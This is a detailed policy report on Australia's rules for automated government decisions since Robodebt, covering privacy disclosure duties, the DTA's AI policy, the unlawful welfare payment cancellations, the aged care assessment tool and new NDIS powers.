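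The government is unlikely to support Kate Chaney MP's bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a press summary on her website. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Chaney replied that her bill showed this could already be done.

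OPAX lists the bill as before Parliament and records no formal vote on it. Bills from independents rarely become law without government support. The site lists five other bills by Chaney. Four have dropped off the Notice Paper (the list of business before the House), and one is still pending.

### Disclosure duties under the Privacy Act

One new duty is already law. A 2024 amendment to the *Privacy Act 1988* requires agencies and many businesses to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

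1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information the program uses, which kinds of decisions it makes alone and which kinds it contributes to. The duty therefore also covers systems that leave the last step to an official. Both OCI and the 2017 version, which gave officers a larger role, would probably have met the conditions for the duty to apply.

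But DHS could have complied without revealing the defect. It could have stated that it used tax office income data to identify and calculate overpayments, which would cover the kind of information and the kind of decision without mentioning averaging. An agency also meets the duty through a general document on a website, so it does not have to notify each person affected.

Some terms are still unsettled. In an issues paper released on 18 May 2026, the information commissioner's office asked what "substantially and directly related" and "arranged for" should cover, and it planned to publish final guidance by September. IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026) includes an example from the paper in which telling staff to use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments would count as arranging for automation. Commercially confidential information about a system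 falls outside the duty, which could matter when an agency buys its software from a private company.

According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025), the government has supported giving people a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions that significantly affect them are made. That right would come closer to what Robodebt's recipients needed, but it is part of a second round of privacy reform that the government has not enacted.

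Agencies also have older duties under freedom of information law to publish, as far as practicable, details of their decision-making powers, along with the rules and procedures they use to make decisions affecting the public. In October 2025 the information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that Acts of Parliament authorise to automate decisions. Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* reports that only four, or 17 per cent, disclosed in this published information that they automated decisions. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published guidelines or policies on it.

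The other 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything, since an agency may be authorised to let computers make decisions without doing so. But a member of the public could not tell from most of the sites whether a computer might decide their case. More than two years after the Commission's report, few of the agencies met even the simplest standard in recommendation 17.1.

### Why individual review cannot fix a systemic fault

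The first standard in 17.1 is a clear path to review. But the law professor Terry Carney argues that reviewing individual decisions cannot correct a fault in the system that produces them. Robodebt supports his argument, since DHS kept averaging other people's income after it lost at the AAT.

Such review also does nothing for people who never ask for it. If 100 people out of 100,000 win their appeals and the agency changes nothing else, it keeps collecting from the other 99,900.

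Individual review is still necessary, since it may be the only quick way for a person to get their money back. It can also provide evidence of a wider problem, as the AAT's decisions did. For that evidence to change anything, someone with enough authority to make the agency respond has to collect and publish it.

The *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has a guidance and appeals panel that can consider cases raising important issues. Other members must have regard to the panel's guidance decisions in similar cases. The tribunal's president can also inform ministers of systemic problems in its caseload. If the AAT had worked this way, a ruling against averaging could have guided later cases, but it would not by itself have stopped the Department of Human Services from sending new debts.

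The same Act restored the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that advises on the whole system of administrative decisions and appeals, after an earlier government had withdrawn its funding. Holmes had recommended bringing it back, possibly with a particular role in reviewing how agencies make decisions, and wanted it to train public servants in administrative law. The council can examine patterns that no single appeal would reveal, but it is an advisory body and does not run the regular technical audits that Holmes described in recommendation 17.2.

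The table shows how far these changes had gone by late 2026. "Enacted" refers to legislation already passed, including duties that begin in December.

| Part of the recommendation | Enacted | Proposed | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1: consistent legal framework | None; separate Acts authorise automation | The government's framework; Chaney's bill | General rules for all agencies |
| 17.1: clear path to review | The ART, with a panel for important cases | Chaney's bill would preserve review and require an override for high-risk systems | A general right to have a person remake an automated decision |
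| 17.1: plain explanation on websites | Privacy policy disclosures from 10 December 2026; older publication duties | A right to request meaningful information; notice and reasons under Chaney's bill | A specific duty to explain online how each process works |
| 17.1: published business rules and algorithms | A general duty to publish rules used in decisions | Publication of system details, in Chaney's policy paper | A specific duty to open algorithms to independent experts |
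| 17.2: body to monitor and audit | The Administrative Review Council, in an advisory role | Audit functions for the Ombudsman under Chaney's bill | A body with a specific power to audit automated decisions |

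## What do the government's AI rules now require of agencies?

Federal agencies that use AI must appoint an official who is accountable for its use and publish a statement about how they use it. From December 2026 they must also register and assess each significant use. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on digital projects and standards, sets these duties in its Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government. The policy applies only to AI, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt, which averaged people's income with a fixed formula. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions does cover systems like this, but the government only encourages agencies to follow it.

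### The policy's two versions

The first version of the policy took effect on 1 September 2024, and version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). The policy binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are departments and agencies that are legally part of the government, including Services Australia. The DTA encourages corporate entities, which are legally separate from the government, to apply it too. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

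The 2024 duties mostly applied to an agency as a whole. Each agency had to appoint an accountable official, notify the DTA of high-risk uses and, from 28 February 2025, publish a transparency statement. Version 2.0 kept these duties and added others for each "use case", a specific application of AI to a task.

The new duties start in stages. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, agencies had six months to adopt a strategic position on how to "embrace" the opportunities of AI. They have twelve months, until mid-December 2026, to create a register, name an owner for each use, begin impact assessments and make AI training compulsory for staff. The deadline for AI systems already in use is 30 April 2027, so a system running when version 2.0 began could continue for more than 16 months without an assessment.

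The Digital Transformation Agency later added *Appendix D*, which sorts AI use into seven patterns, such as decision-making and analytics, and six domains, such as service delivery. Agencies must use these categories in their public statements.

### What an agency must do before launch

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* describes the process for a new system:

1. Check whether the policy covers the planned use. Meeting one of five criteria is enough. They include a risk of more than insignificant harm, a material influence on administrative decisions and the use of personal information.
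2. If it does, add the use to the agency's register, with the name of its accountable owner.
3. Assess its likely impacts, starting at the design stage, and apply any agreed safeguards before launch.
4. If the risk would be high without safeguards, report the use to the accountable official and have a board or senior executive oversee it.
5. On deciding to launch a high-risk system, notify the DTA, and then review the system at least once every 12 months.

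The agency carries out every step itself and does not need approval from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA's *Standard for accountability* says that notification "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". Each agency also sends the DTA its register every six months.

The public sees much less. The agency can keep its register private. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires the public statement to describe the kinds of AI the agency uses and its safeguards, and to disclose whether AI may significantly affect the public. The statement does not have to list individual systems, so a person who received a debt notice might be unable to tell from the statement whether AI was used in their case.

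The policy sets no penalty for breach. The transparency standard explains one missed deadline, by two small bodies that set accounting and auditing standards. The DTA did not reach them until 26 March 2025, almost a month after their statements were due, and they complied the next day. This case doesn't show what the DTA would do if an agency refused to comply.

### Human oversight

The policy does not require a person to check an AI system's result before it takes effect. One criterion for coverage is that the system could significantly affect the public "without human review". An agency that plans to remove human review must therefore assess the system, but it can still go ahead with the plan.

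The Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values*, part of the guidance for officials completing an assessment, gives more detailed advice. Officials should consider whether the decision-maker will be able to override the AI, what information that person needs to oversee it, how to leave the final judgement with that person "where appropriate", and what records of their reasoning to keep.

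The point about information matters most for a scheme like Robodebt because, as Deanna Amato's case showed, an officer with no better evidence can make little use of the power to override. An agency can also consider providing an override and decide against it.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* states another principle, that officials must be able to "explain, justify and take ownership of" decisions they make using AI. Amato's officer explained the decision by accurately recording that Amato had not answered two calls, but this did not justify the debt.

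Agencies' public AI statements may now reveal less about human involvement. The 2024 version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* required agencies to classify uses that could significantly affect people "without a human intermediary or intervention". The current standard covers any AI use that may significantly affect the public, including uses where an official takes the last step, but agencies no longer have to identify the uses with no human involvement.

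### Would the definition of AI have covered Robodebt?

The policy uses a definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The definition appears in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* and the appendices that follow it. The table applies each part of the definition to OCI, the 2016 automated version of the scheme.

| Part of the definition | How it applies to OCI | Met? |
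|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based system" | Software calculated debts and sent notices | Yes |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | DHS built it to find and recover overpayments | Yes |
| "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Officials chose the averaging formula, and the software applied it | Probably not |
| "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | It produced letters, debts and penalties | Yes |
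| "Can influence physical or virtual environments" | It changed people's records and led to the recovery of money from them | Yes |
| Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | It needed little staff work and never changed its own rules | Not a separate test |

Whether OCI fits the definition depends on the word "infers". The definition refers to a system that infers *how* to generate its outputs, and DHS officials had already decided that for OCI. DHS did infer something in the everyday sense, since it drew a conclusion about each fortnight from an annual total. A model trained on past payroll records to estimate fortnightly earnings would fit the definition much better, because it would get its method from the data.

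An agency could argue that a complex set of handwritten rules is a form of inference and so meets the definition, which does not mention machine learning. Appendix D's examples of AI use include "benefit determinations", "payment adjustments" and "generating standard notifications", all of which resemble what OCI did. However, the appendix only classifies systems that already count as AI.

Other evidence supports the narrower reading. The register's field for the type of AI technology has four options (generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision), none of which describes income averaging. The tax office's transparency statement, in a copy kept by ANU Cybernetics, also distinguishes AI from automation. It describes a form of analytics that does not infer how to generate outputs, and notes that automated processes can run without AI.

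The policy could therefore exclude OCI but cover a more sophisticated system doing the same job. If DHS had estimated fortnightly earnings with machine learning, the policy would have covered the system simply because it used personal information. An agency can choose a simple formula for good reasons, such as making its decisions easier to explain, but the formula can do just as much harm if it is wrong.

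#### If the policy had applied anyway

If DHS had treated OCI as AI, it could not have relied on the policy's exemption for early experiments. The exemption excludes experiments that risk harming people, and the 2015 pilot raised debts against real recipients. DHS would have had to assess the system before launch, name an owner and keep monitoring the results, which would at least have left a record of who was responsible for the averaging rule.

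The assessment might still have missed the defect. The DTA's guidance has a table for rating the seriousness of eight risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence. The table does not list unlawful decisions or false debts, so DHS would have had to fit them under another heading, such as public confidence.

Under the guidance, agencies should identify the laws that apply and involve their lawyers if they are uncertain. Officials should also record whether the agency has obtained legal advice. If it has, they should describe the subject but leave out what the lawyers advised, because the agency could otherwise lose its right to keep the advice confidential. Had this guidance applied in 2015, an official could have written "compliance with social security law" without disclosing that lawyers had warned income averaging might breach that law.

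Oversight by a senior executive would also have depended on who had the job. A natural choice could have been Malisa Golightly, the senior DHS official who kept the pilot briefing from the department's secretary. The yearly review would have considered whether the system was "operating as intended" and whether DHS was managing the risks. Averaging was operating as DHS intended, so a reviewer would have had to question the decision to use it.

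### The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (current edition March 2025) is more relevant to Robodebt because it covers automated systems whether or not they use AI.

Australian Government Architecture, an official website of digital policies and standards, lists six subjects in the guide:

- whether automation suits the decision
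- compliance with administrative law
- privacy
- project governance
- checks that the system remains accurate
- transparency and accountability

The guide applies equally to systems that agencies build and those they buy. According to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, the guide's key risks include inaccurate decisions and unclear reasons, two of the main problems with OCI.

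Compliance with the law is one of the guide's main subjects, so a project team using it would have had good reason to compare averaging with the fortnightly income test. The team would also have had reason to keep checking the debts for accuracy after the launch. The AI policy's assessment also includes legal questions, but it applies only to systems that count as AI.

Yet DHS already had access to such a guide eight years before it piloted Robodebt in 2015. According to the 2019 edition of the Ombudsman's guide, a working group from several agencies published the original in February 2007. It built on an Administrative Review Council report that contained 27 principles for automated assistance with decisions. The 2025 edition may be better, but the government still only "encourages" agencies to apply it, so an agency determined to meet a savings target could ignore it as well.

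The guide does have some influence on new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) refers officials to it when they prepare legislation that would let a computer make decisions. But a department adding automation under an existing power, such as section 6A of the social security law, may not need a new bill, so its officials may not be referred to the guide.

### Services Australia's own strategy

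Services Australia, which replaced DHS, has set itself rules covering both AI and ordinary automation. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025) reports more than 600 automated processes in October 2024. About 95 per cent of its automation follows fixed rules. If that share applies to the 600 processes, about 570 of them probably fall outside the DTA's policy.

The strategy divides this rule-based automation into three kinds. Some programs handle a claim from beginning to end. Others pause while an officer completes certain tasks, then resume. The third kind copies a human operator's routine actions, such as logging in to an application and moving data between systems.

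Before any new project starts, staff use a scoping tool to rate its risk as high, medium, low or none, and the project must meet the agency's governance and assurance requirements. The agency promises to experiment first in "closely controlled offline environments" and to pause a system immediately if it stops meeting requirements. It also plans to build in "off" switches and ways for people to opt out.

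Some of these promises directly address mistakes made under Robodebt. In an offline trial, DHS could have averaged old income records and compared the results with payslips before sending anyone a debt notice. The strategy also provides for a committee from several departments to review projects "where appropriate". DHS had intended to develop Robodebt alone, and such a committee might have involved DSS before the plan was ready for Cabinet.

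The commitment to human review is weaker. Services Australia promises to have a person check AI outputs "where appropriate", but makes no equally specific promise for rule-based systems. It has no separate test for a system that raises debts or cuts payments. The risk rating might lead to stricter treatment of those systems, but that would depend on the people doing the rating.

The strategy also does little about older systems. In 2025 Services Australia was only "considering" a review of its past automation. Checks on new projects may not find an unlawful rule in an old program. Income apportionment lasted at least 17 years, which is a good reason to do the review.

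Services Australia has made the general manager of automation and architecture its accountable official under the AI policy. This manager should understand the technology well, but someone responsible for automation may also have reasons to keep a project going. The DTA lets agencies choose an official from a policy or business area instead.

The three documents compare as follows:

| Document | Covers fixed rules like averaging? | Must agencies follow it? | Before an adverse decision is automated |
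|---|---|---|---|
| DTA's AI policy | Probably not | Yes, most federal agencies, but with no stated penalty | Impact assessment if the system uses AI; no compulsory human check |
| Ombudsman's guide | Yes | No, though the government encourages it | Assess suitability, legal compliance, privacy and accuracy |
| Services Australia's strategy | Yes | It sets Services Australia's own requirements | Risk rating and internal approval; no separate test for adverse decisions |

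### What agencies tell the public about automation

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) has checked how much agencies disclose in practice. Its review, described earlier, found that only four of 23 agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. The OAIC released the review, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, on 21 January 2026.

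In a desktop review, OAIC staff examined only the agencies' websites. They looked for the details of decision-making powers and rules that section 8(2) of the *Freedom of Information Act 1982* requires agencies to publish, according to a Sparke Helmore summary of the report.

This method can show that a website lacks information but not how the agency makes its decisions. It does not test whether an automated system is accurate or lawful, or whether an affected person receives an explanation by letter. The 23 agencies selected all had legal authority to automate, so the 17 per cent disclosure rate may not hold for the rest of the government.

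Reports of the results differ slightly. According to IDM, 74 per cent of the agencies could not be identified from public information as users of automation. That is about 17 agencies, two fewer than the 19 that did not disclose using automation.

Elizabeth Tydd, the Information Commissioner, said the law already "requires this type of information to be available to the public". But the report also acknowledged that agencies needed more guidance, according to GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved*, so some agencies may have stayed silent because they were unsure what to publish.

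The OAIC then drafted changes to its freedom of information guidelines. In a submission on the draft, the Attorney-General's Department described the publication duties more cautiously than Tydd had, saying they "may require disclosure" of automated decision-making. In that passage, the department did not dispute the review's findings.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, was more positive. Its *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* agreed that agencies should publish how they use generative AI to support their work, and treated AI as one type of automated decision-making. If agencies take the same approach, they will have to disclose systems with fixed rules as well as those that use AI. An agency could not then leave a scheme like OCI off its website on the grounds that the software only did division.

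## Can staff overrule the automated systems used in social services today?

Staff can stop some automated decisions but not others, and the software may not let them use a power the law gives them. In 2022 Parliament let officers decide whether to cancel certain job seekers' payments, but the computer system kept cancelling them automatically for more than two years. In aged care, assessors cannot change the classification that software gives an older person. In August 2026 Parliament allowed computers to make National Disability Insurance Scheme decisions that require judgement.

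| System | The computer's part | The official's part | Can the official change the result? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework, for job seekers | Cancelled the payment once an officer recorded a failure | Decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse | Only by accepting the excuse | Nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate, as the law required |
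| Integrated Assessment Tool, for aged care | Sets the classification | Enters information about the person | No | The person who made the assessment cannot correct the result |
| Disability insurance amendments | May make "evaluative determinations" | Depends on how the government uses the power | Depends on how the government uses the power | The law is new, and critics fear another Robodebt |

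### How a job seeker loses a payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for job seekers who do not complete compulsory tasks, called mutual obligations, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Outsourced employment services providers set the tasks for most people. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules, and Services Australia reduces and cancels payments. A large, mostly automated computer system supports both agencies.

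The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the penalties were designed to build up:

1. A person who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews them to find out whether they are capable of meeting their obligations.
3. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable, they enter the "Penalty Zone".
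4. In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'.
5. The third failure leads to cancellation. The person has to apply again and receives nothing for four weeks.

A person who meets every requirement for three months in the Penalty Zone goes back to having no demerits.

This process involved far more human judgement than OCI, the 2016 version of Robodebt. By the time someone's payment was at risk of cancellation, a provider and Services Australia had each assessed them. A Services Australia officer then examined the latest failure and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. The payment continued if the officer accepted the excuse; otherwise, the officer recorded the failure and the software immediately cancelled the payment.

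Job seekers could not formally challenge some of these judgements. In its instructions to staff, Services Australia says that the outcome of a capability assessment is not a decision under social security law, so a job seeker cannot have it reviewed. Yet that outcome determines whether the person enters the Penalty Zone.

### When "must" became "may"

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* provided that the secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Once an officer had rejected the person's excuse, the officer had nothing more to decide, so software could cancel the payment without skipping any step in the Act.

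Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". Officers now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to the person's failure, even if the excuse was poor. The government's explanatory notes to the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. An officer could find that the person had no good reason for being late and still decide that four weeks without money was too harsh.

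The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded the failure, and officers did not consider the new question before recording it. An officer could prevent the cancellation only by accepting the excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the cancellations were unlawful because neither the system nor the officers had exercised the discretion.

Using a computer did not by itself make the decisions unlawful. Section 6A of the same Act allows automated decisions, and according to Anderson's guide to automation, courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. But a person or program making a decision must consider everything the law requires it to consider. This program responded to a recorded failure and had no step for weighing the person's circumstances.

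Averaging was unlawful from the start of Robodebt, but this part of the compliance system became unlawful only when Parliament amended the Act. A legal check before the system's launch in 2018 would not have found the problem, so someone had to check the software against the law again in 2022.

### Why nobody updated the software

DEWR did not expect the amendment to change anything. Staff already restored payments quickly if they accepted a person's excuse soon after a cancellation, and the department wanted the law to support that practice. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had not planned or made any changes to its processes. But the wording Parliament passed gave officers a broad choice about whether to cancel at all.

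DEWR told Anderson that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". The department's policy staff, who asked for the amendment, assumed its lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would mean in practice. Neither group asked enough questions to discover that the wording conflicted with the software.

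DEWR had good reason to be careful, because it knew that the system could penalise people wrongly. In April 2020 its IT staff had found a fault that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting on 27 April, DEWR emailed that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia. It offered to revisit the matter if any effects emerged.

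Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show Anderson any record of how it had reached its view. The government introduced the bill on 27 May. The amendment was a small part of a large bill that officials were preparing quickly. This helps explain the mistake, but it also made the unanswered question more important.

In 2015, DHS officials hid the role of averaging from colleagues who objected to it. Anderson, by contrast, describes poor communication and false assumptions in the case of the 2022 amendment. The people affected still lost their payments unlawfully, so a safeguard against dishonest officials would not have been enough to protect them.

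The agencies' later checks could also miss errors in how the agencies understood the law. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not satisfy Anderson that anyone had checked those rules against the Act. Services Australia had a quality system for finding decisions without legal support, but its checkers were unlikely to flag the cancellations because both agencies believed the cancellations were lawful. Staff had spent years applying the unlawful rule of income apportionment for much the same reason.

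### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, external lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice about it. It received a draft in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The lawyers finalised their advice in September 2024.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He was much firmer that it should have stopped by March 2024, when the risk was close to a certainty. He thought DEWR had left job seekers to bear that risk instead of bearing it itself.

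DEWR could have paused the cancellations with little harm while it waited for a final opinion. If the draft opinion had turned out to be wrong, some people would have kept payments that the department could have cancelled. By continuing, the department risked leaving people on very low incomes with no payment for at least four weeks. Even before a penalty, the usual JobSeeker rates were below the A$978 a fortnight that researchers estimated as the poverty line for a single adult.

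The delay also came after Catherine Holmes had responded to Robodebt's unfinished Clayton Utz draft by recommending a three-month limit for dealing with draft legal advice. For the draft on cancellations, that period would have ended in June 2024, but DEWR did not tell the Ombudsman's office about the problem until November.

### Who lost payments, and what they got back

DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* counts 985 cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. After those cancellations were paused, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a different part of the Act, section 42AM. It covers people who do not "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks of a suspension. DEWR paused the section 42AM cancellations on 24 September 2024.

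Officers who considered all the relevant information might still have cancelled some of the payments that were cancelled unlawfully. To decide whom to compensate, DEWR checked the records that it, Services Australia and the providers had held at the time. If the original decision had not taken all the relevant information into account, DEWR repaid what the person had lost.

By 2 October 2025, DEWR had repaid more than A$870,000 to more than 600 people, over six in ten of those affected. The missing step probably mattered for many of them, because information that could have influenced an officer was already on file. It asked the others for more evidence, such as proof of illness, family violence or unstable housing. That placed some of the burden on people who might struggle to document events from several years earlier, as Robodebt's recipients did.

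In a second Commonwealth Ombudsman report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, Anderson again examined compensation, as well as decisions by providers. He recommended that DEWR supervise providers more closely, partly by monitoring trends in their data. A provider's judgement about a missed appointment can start the process that ends in cancellation, so reviewing only the final decision would leave earlier mistakes uncorrected.

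### Which penalties stopped, and which returned

DEWR paused more penalties as it found other parts of the system that did not follow the law or were not reliable enough. The consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the software in June 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte found that the software was increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. The software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation. Repeated changes to the system had also had unanticipated effects, some of which had harmed job seekers.

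The table draws on the dates that DEWR has published for each pause.

| Penalty | Paused | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through a voluntary act or misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
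| Reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Still paused |

Ordinary suspensions for missing a task continued throughout. A suspension stops a person's money until they do what DEWR requires, and they then receive the full amount. Someone with no savings can still miss a rent payment in the meantime.

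#### How the resumed cancellations work

A person who misses a task or refuses suitable work has five business days to give a valid reason or start meeting their requirements again. If they do neither, their payment stops, and they receive a notice setting out what they must do to reconnect. They then have four weeks to do it or give a valid reason. If they miss that deadline, their payment may be cancelled.

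DEWR cleared all existing failures and lifted all active suspensions before restarting the process. It also changed the software to calculate the four weeks from the correct dates and to send the notices properly. The notices now explain more clearly what a person has to do, what happens if they do not, and how to ask for a review. Provider staff must complete training before they can use the system's compliance functions, and a new team monitors whether the framework works as intended.

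The department added a human check to suspensions for refusing work. Before suspending a payment, a provider has to declare that it is satisfied the person refused or failed to accept the job. DEWR's list of improvements includes no equivalent check by an official before a payment is cancelled for a missed reconnection deadline.

The government has promised more human involvement. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan (2026), the secretary of DEWR, discussed the penalties that remain paused and described a commitment to involve people in key parts of the decision-making process and to apply discretion properly "where required by law". He expected those penalties to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once the safeguards were ready.

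The Antipoverty Centre (2026) claimed in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed powers let the government cancel payments "without human oversight". The group campaigns against all compulsory activities for welfare recipients, but DEWR's account of the changes gives little reason to doubt this claim. Services Australia's staff instructions list these cancellations among the agency's decisions, but that doesn't necessarily mean a person makes them, because a program's decision can count as an official's under section 6A.

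Under both Robodebt and the reconnection rule, a person who does not respond can lose money without an official considering their case. An important legal difference is that section 42AM penalises the failure to reconnect itself, whereas not answering a Robodebt letter did not show that someone had earned more than they declared. A computer applying section 42AM can therefore hold the main fact it needs, provided that it has the right date and the person received the notice.

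DEWR's corrections to dates and notices address those two conditions. They do less for a person who is in hospital, has lost their phone or has nowhere to receive mail. That person may have a valid reason, but the system cannot take it into account unless they, or someone acting for them, report it in time. An officer who tried to reach them and checked their file could sometimes find the reason before their payment stopped. They can ask for a review only after they learn of the cancellation.

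#### The objections

Five organisations on DEWR's own reference group for the framework opposed the restart. In a joint statement published a week beforehand (Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*), they argued that the department had not shown how it would prevent further unfair and unlawful decisions, and questioned whether the suspensions were lawful. They added that people seeking help with a penalty routinely waited more than three hours on the department's phone line. Anyone who cannot get through may be unable to resolve a problem within the five days allowed.

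The groups said the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under these rules before the pause. The unlawful cancellations for persistent failures averaged about 440 a year. If the groups' figure is right, DEWR has restarted a much more common penalty first. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean about 800 wrong cancellations a year, almost as many as the Ombudsman's investigation covered in total.

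Two of the organisations gave their own figures. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal services, estimated that the government had illegally cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. That is more than 300 times DEWR's count for persistent failures, so it must mostly concern other types of cancellation. The statement does not explain how the organisation calculated the figure. The National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Services reported that 46 per cent of the people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024 were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

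The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) raised similar objections in August. DEWR replies that it has fixed the faults in the provisions it has restarted and will stop a decision again if it has reasonable concerns about its lawfulness. It also presents the restart as part of a return to lawful administration, since Parliament enacted the penalties and has not repealed them. However, the Act now gives officers discretion over some penalties, so administering it lawfully does not always require imposing them.

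### The protections Parliament ordered in 2022

The same 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the DEWR secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal safeguards for technology in employment services, but set no deadline. The framework had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility.

DEWR drafted the safeguards in 2022 and 2023. Although they were already compulsory, it put them on hold after the Royal Commission because it wanted them to match the framework for automated decisions across government that the Attorney-General's Department was planning. The government has still not produced that framework.

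The Commonwealth Ombudsman rejected this reason for the delay. DEWR could have made the safeguards and revised them later if they conflicted with the general rules. Job seekers would then have had some protection while the automated system was suspending and cancelling their payments. He found that the secretary had failed to comply with the law.

DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when cancellations resumed on 26 October. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, objected that the penalties had returned before the protections were in place. DEWR had already changed its software and training to provide some safeguards, but a department can change its own procedures more easily than rules it has made under an Act.

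### Aged care assessors without an override

The Integrated Assessment Tool has been mandatory in aged care since November 2025. An assessor enters information about an older person's health and daily life, and software uses it to set a classification. The classification affects how much government-funded care the person can receive. The assessor cannot override it, even if they think it is wrong.

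The officer who raised Deanna Amato's debt had no useful evidence of what she earned each fortnight. An aged care assessor, by contrast, has the evidence a reviewer needs but lacks the authority to use it. The assessor may have spoken to the person, seen how they manage at home and noticed a problem that the questions do not capture.

Assessors can still affect the result through the information they enter. A well-meaning assessor could exaggerate one difficulty to make up for another that the tool does not count properly. The person might then get suitable care, but their record would be less accurate, and officials would find it harder to detect the tool's fault. With an open override, the assessor could enter accurate answers, change the classification and record why. Officials could then learn what to fix from patterns of similar overrides.

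People have made at least 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman has opened an investigation. As with complaints about Robodebt, the number of requests does not measure how often the results are wrong. It would be better evidence to have experienced assessors classify a random sample of cases without seeing the software's classifications.

The government has defended the tool. The best general argument for a fixed method is consistency, because assessors could otherwise classify people with the same needs differently. An unrestricted override could bring that problem back. But the government could keep much of the consistency without making the software's answer final by requiring assessors to give reasons and having a senior colleague check large changes.

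A bill on the subject was intended to let assessors use their professional judgement again. This would help people at the time of the assessment, before they went without care or had to begin a review. It would work only if assessors had enough time to use their judgement and were not pressured to accept the software's result.

### Computers and "evaluative determinations" in disability insurance

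The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disability. According to *Robodebt encore* (Weisenberger, 2026), amendments to the scheme passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 and the House of Representatives the next day, and became law on 20 August. The amendments allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", according to an iTnews report on the bill.

In ordinary legal use, an evaluative decision requires someone to weigh the facts against a standard that leaves room for judgement. One example is deciding whether a particular kind of support is reasonable for someone. The answer may depend on their disability, what relatives can do and how the support would change their daily life, and two careful officials might disagree. Working out how much a payment falls when a person earns A$400 is not evaluative, because the formula gives one answer.

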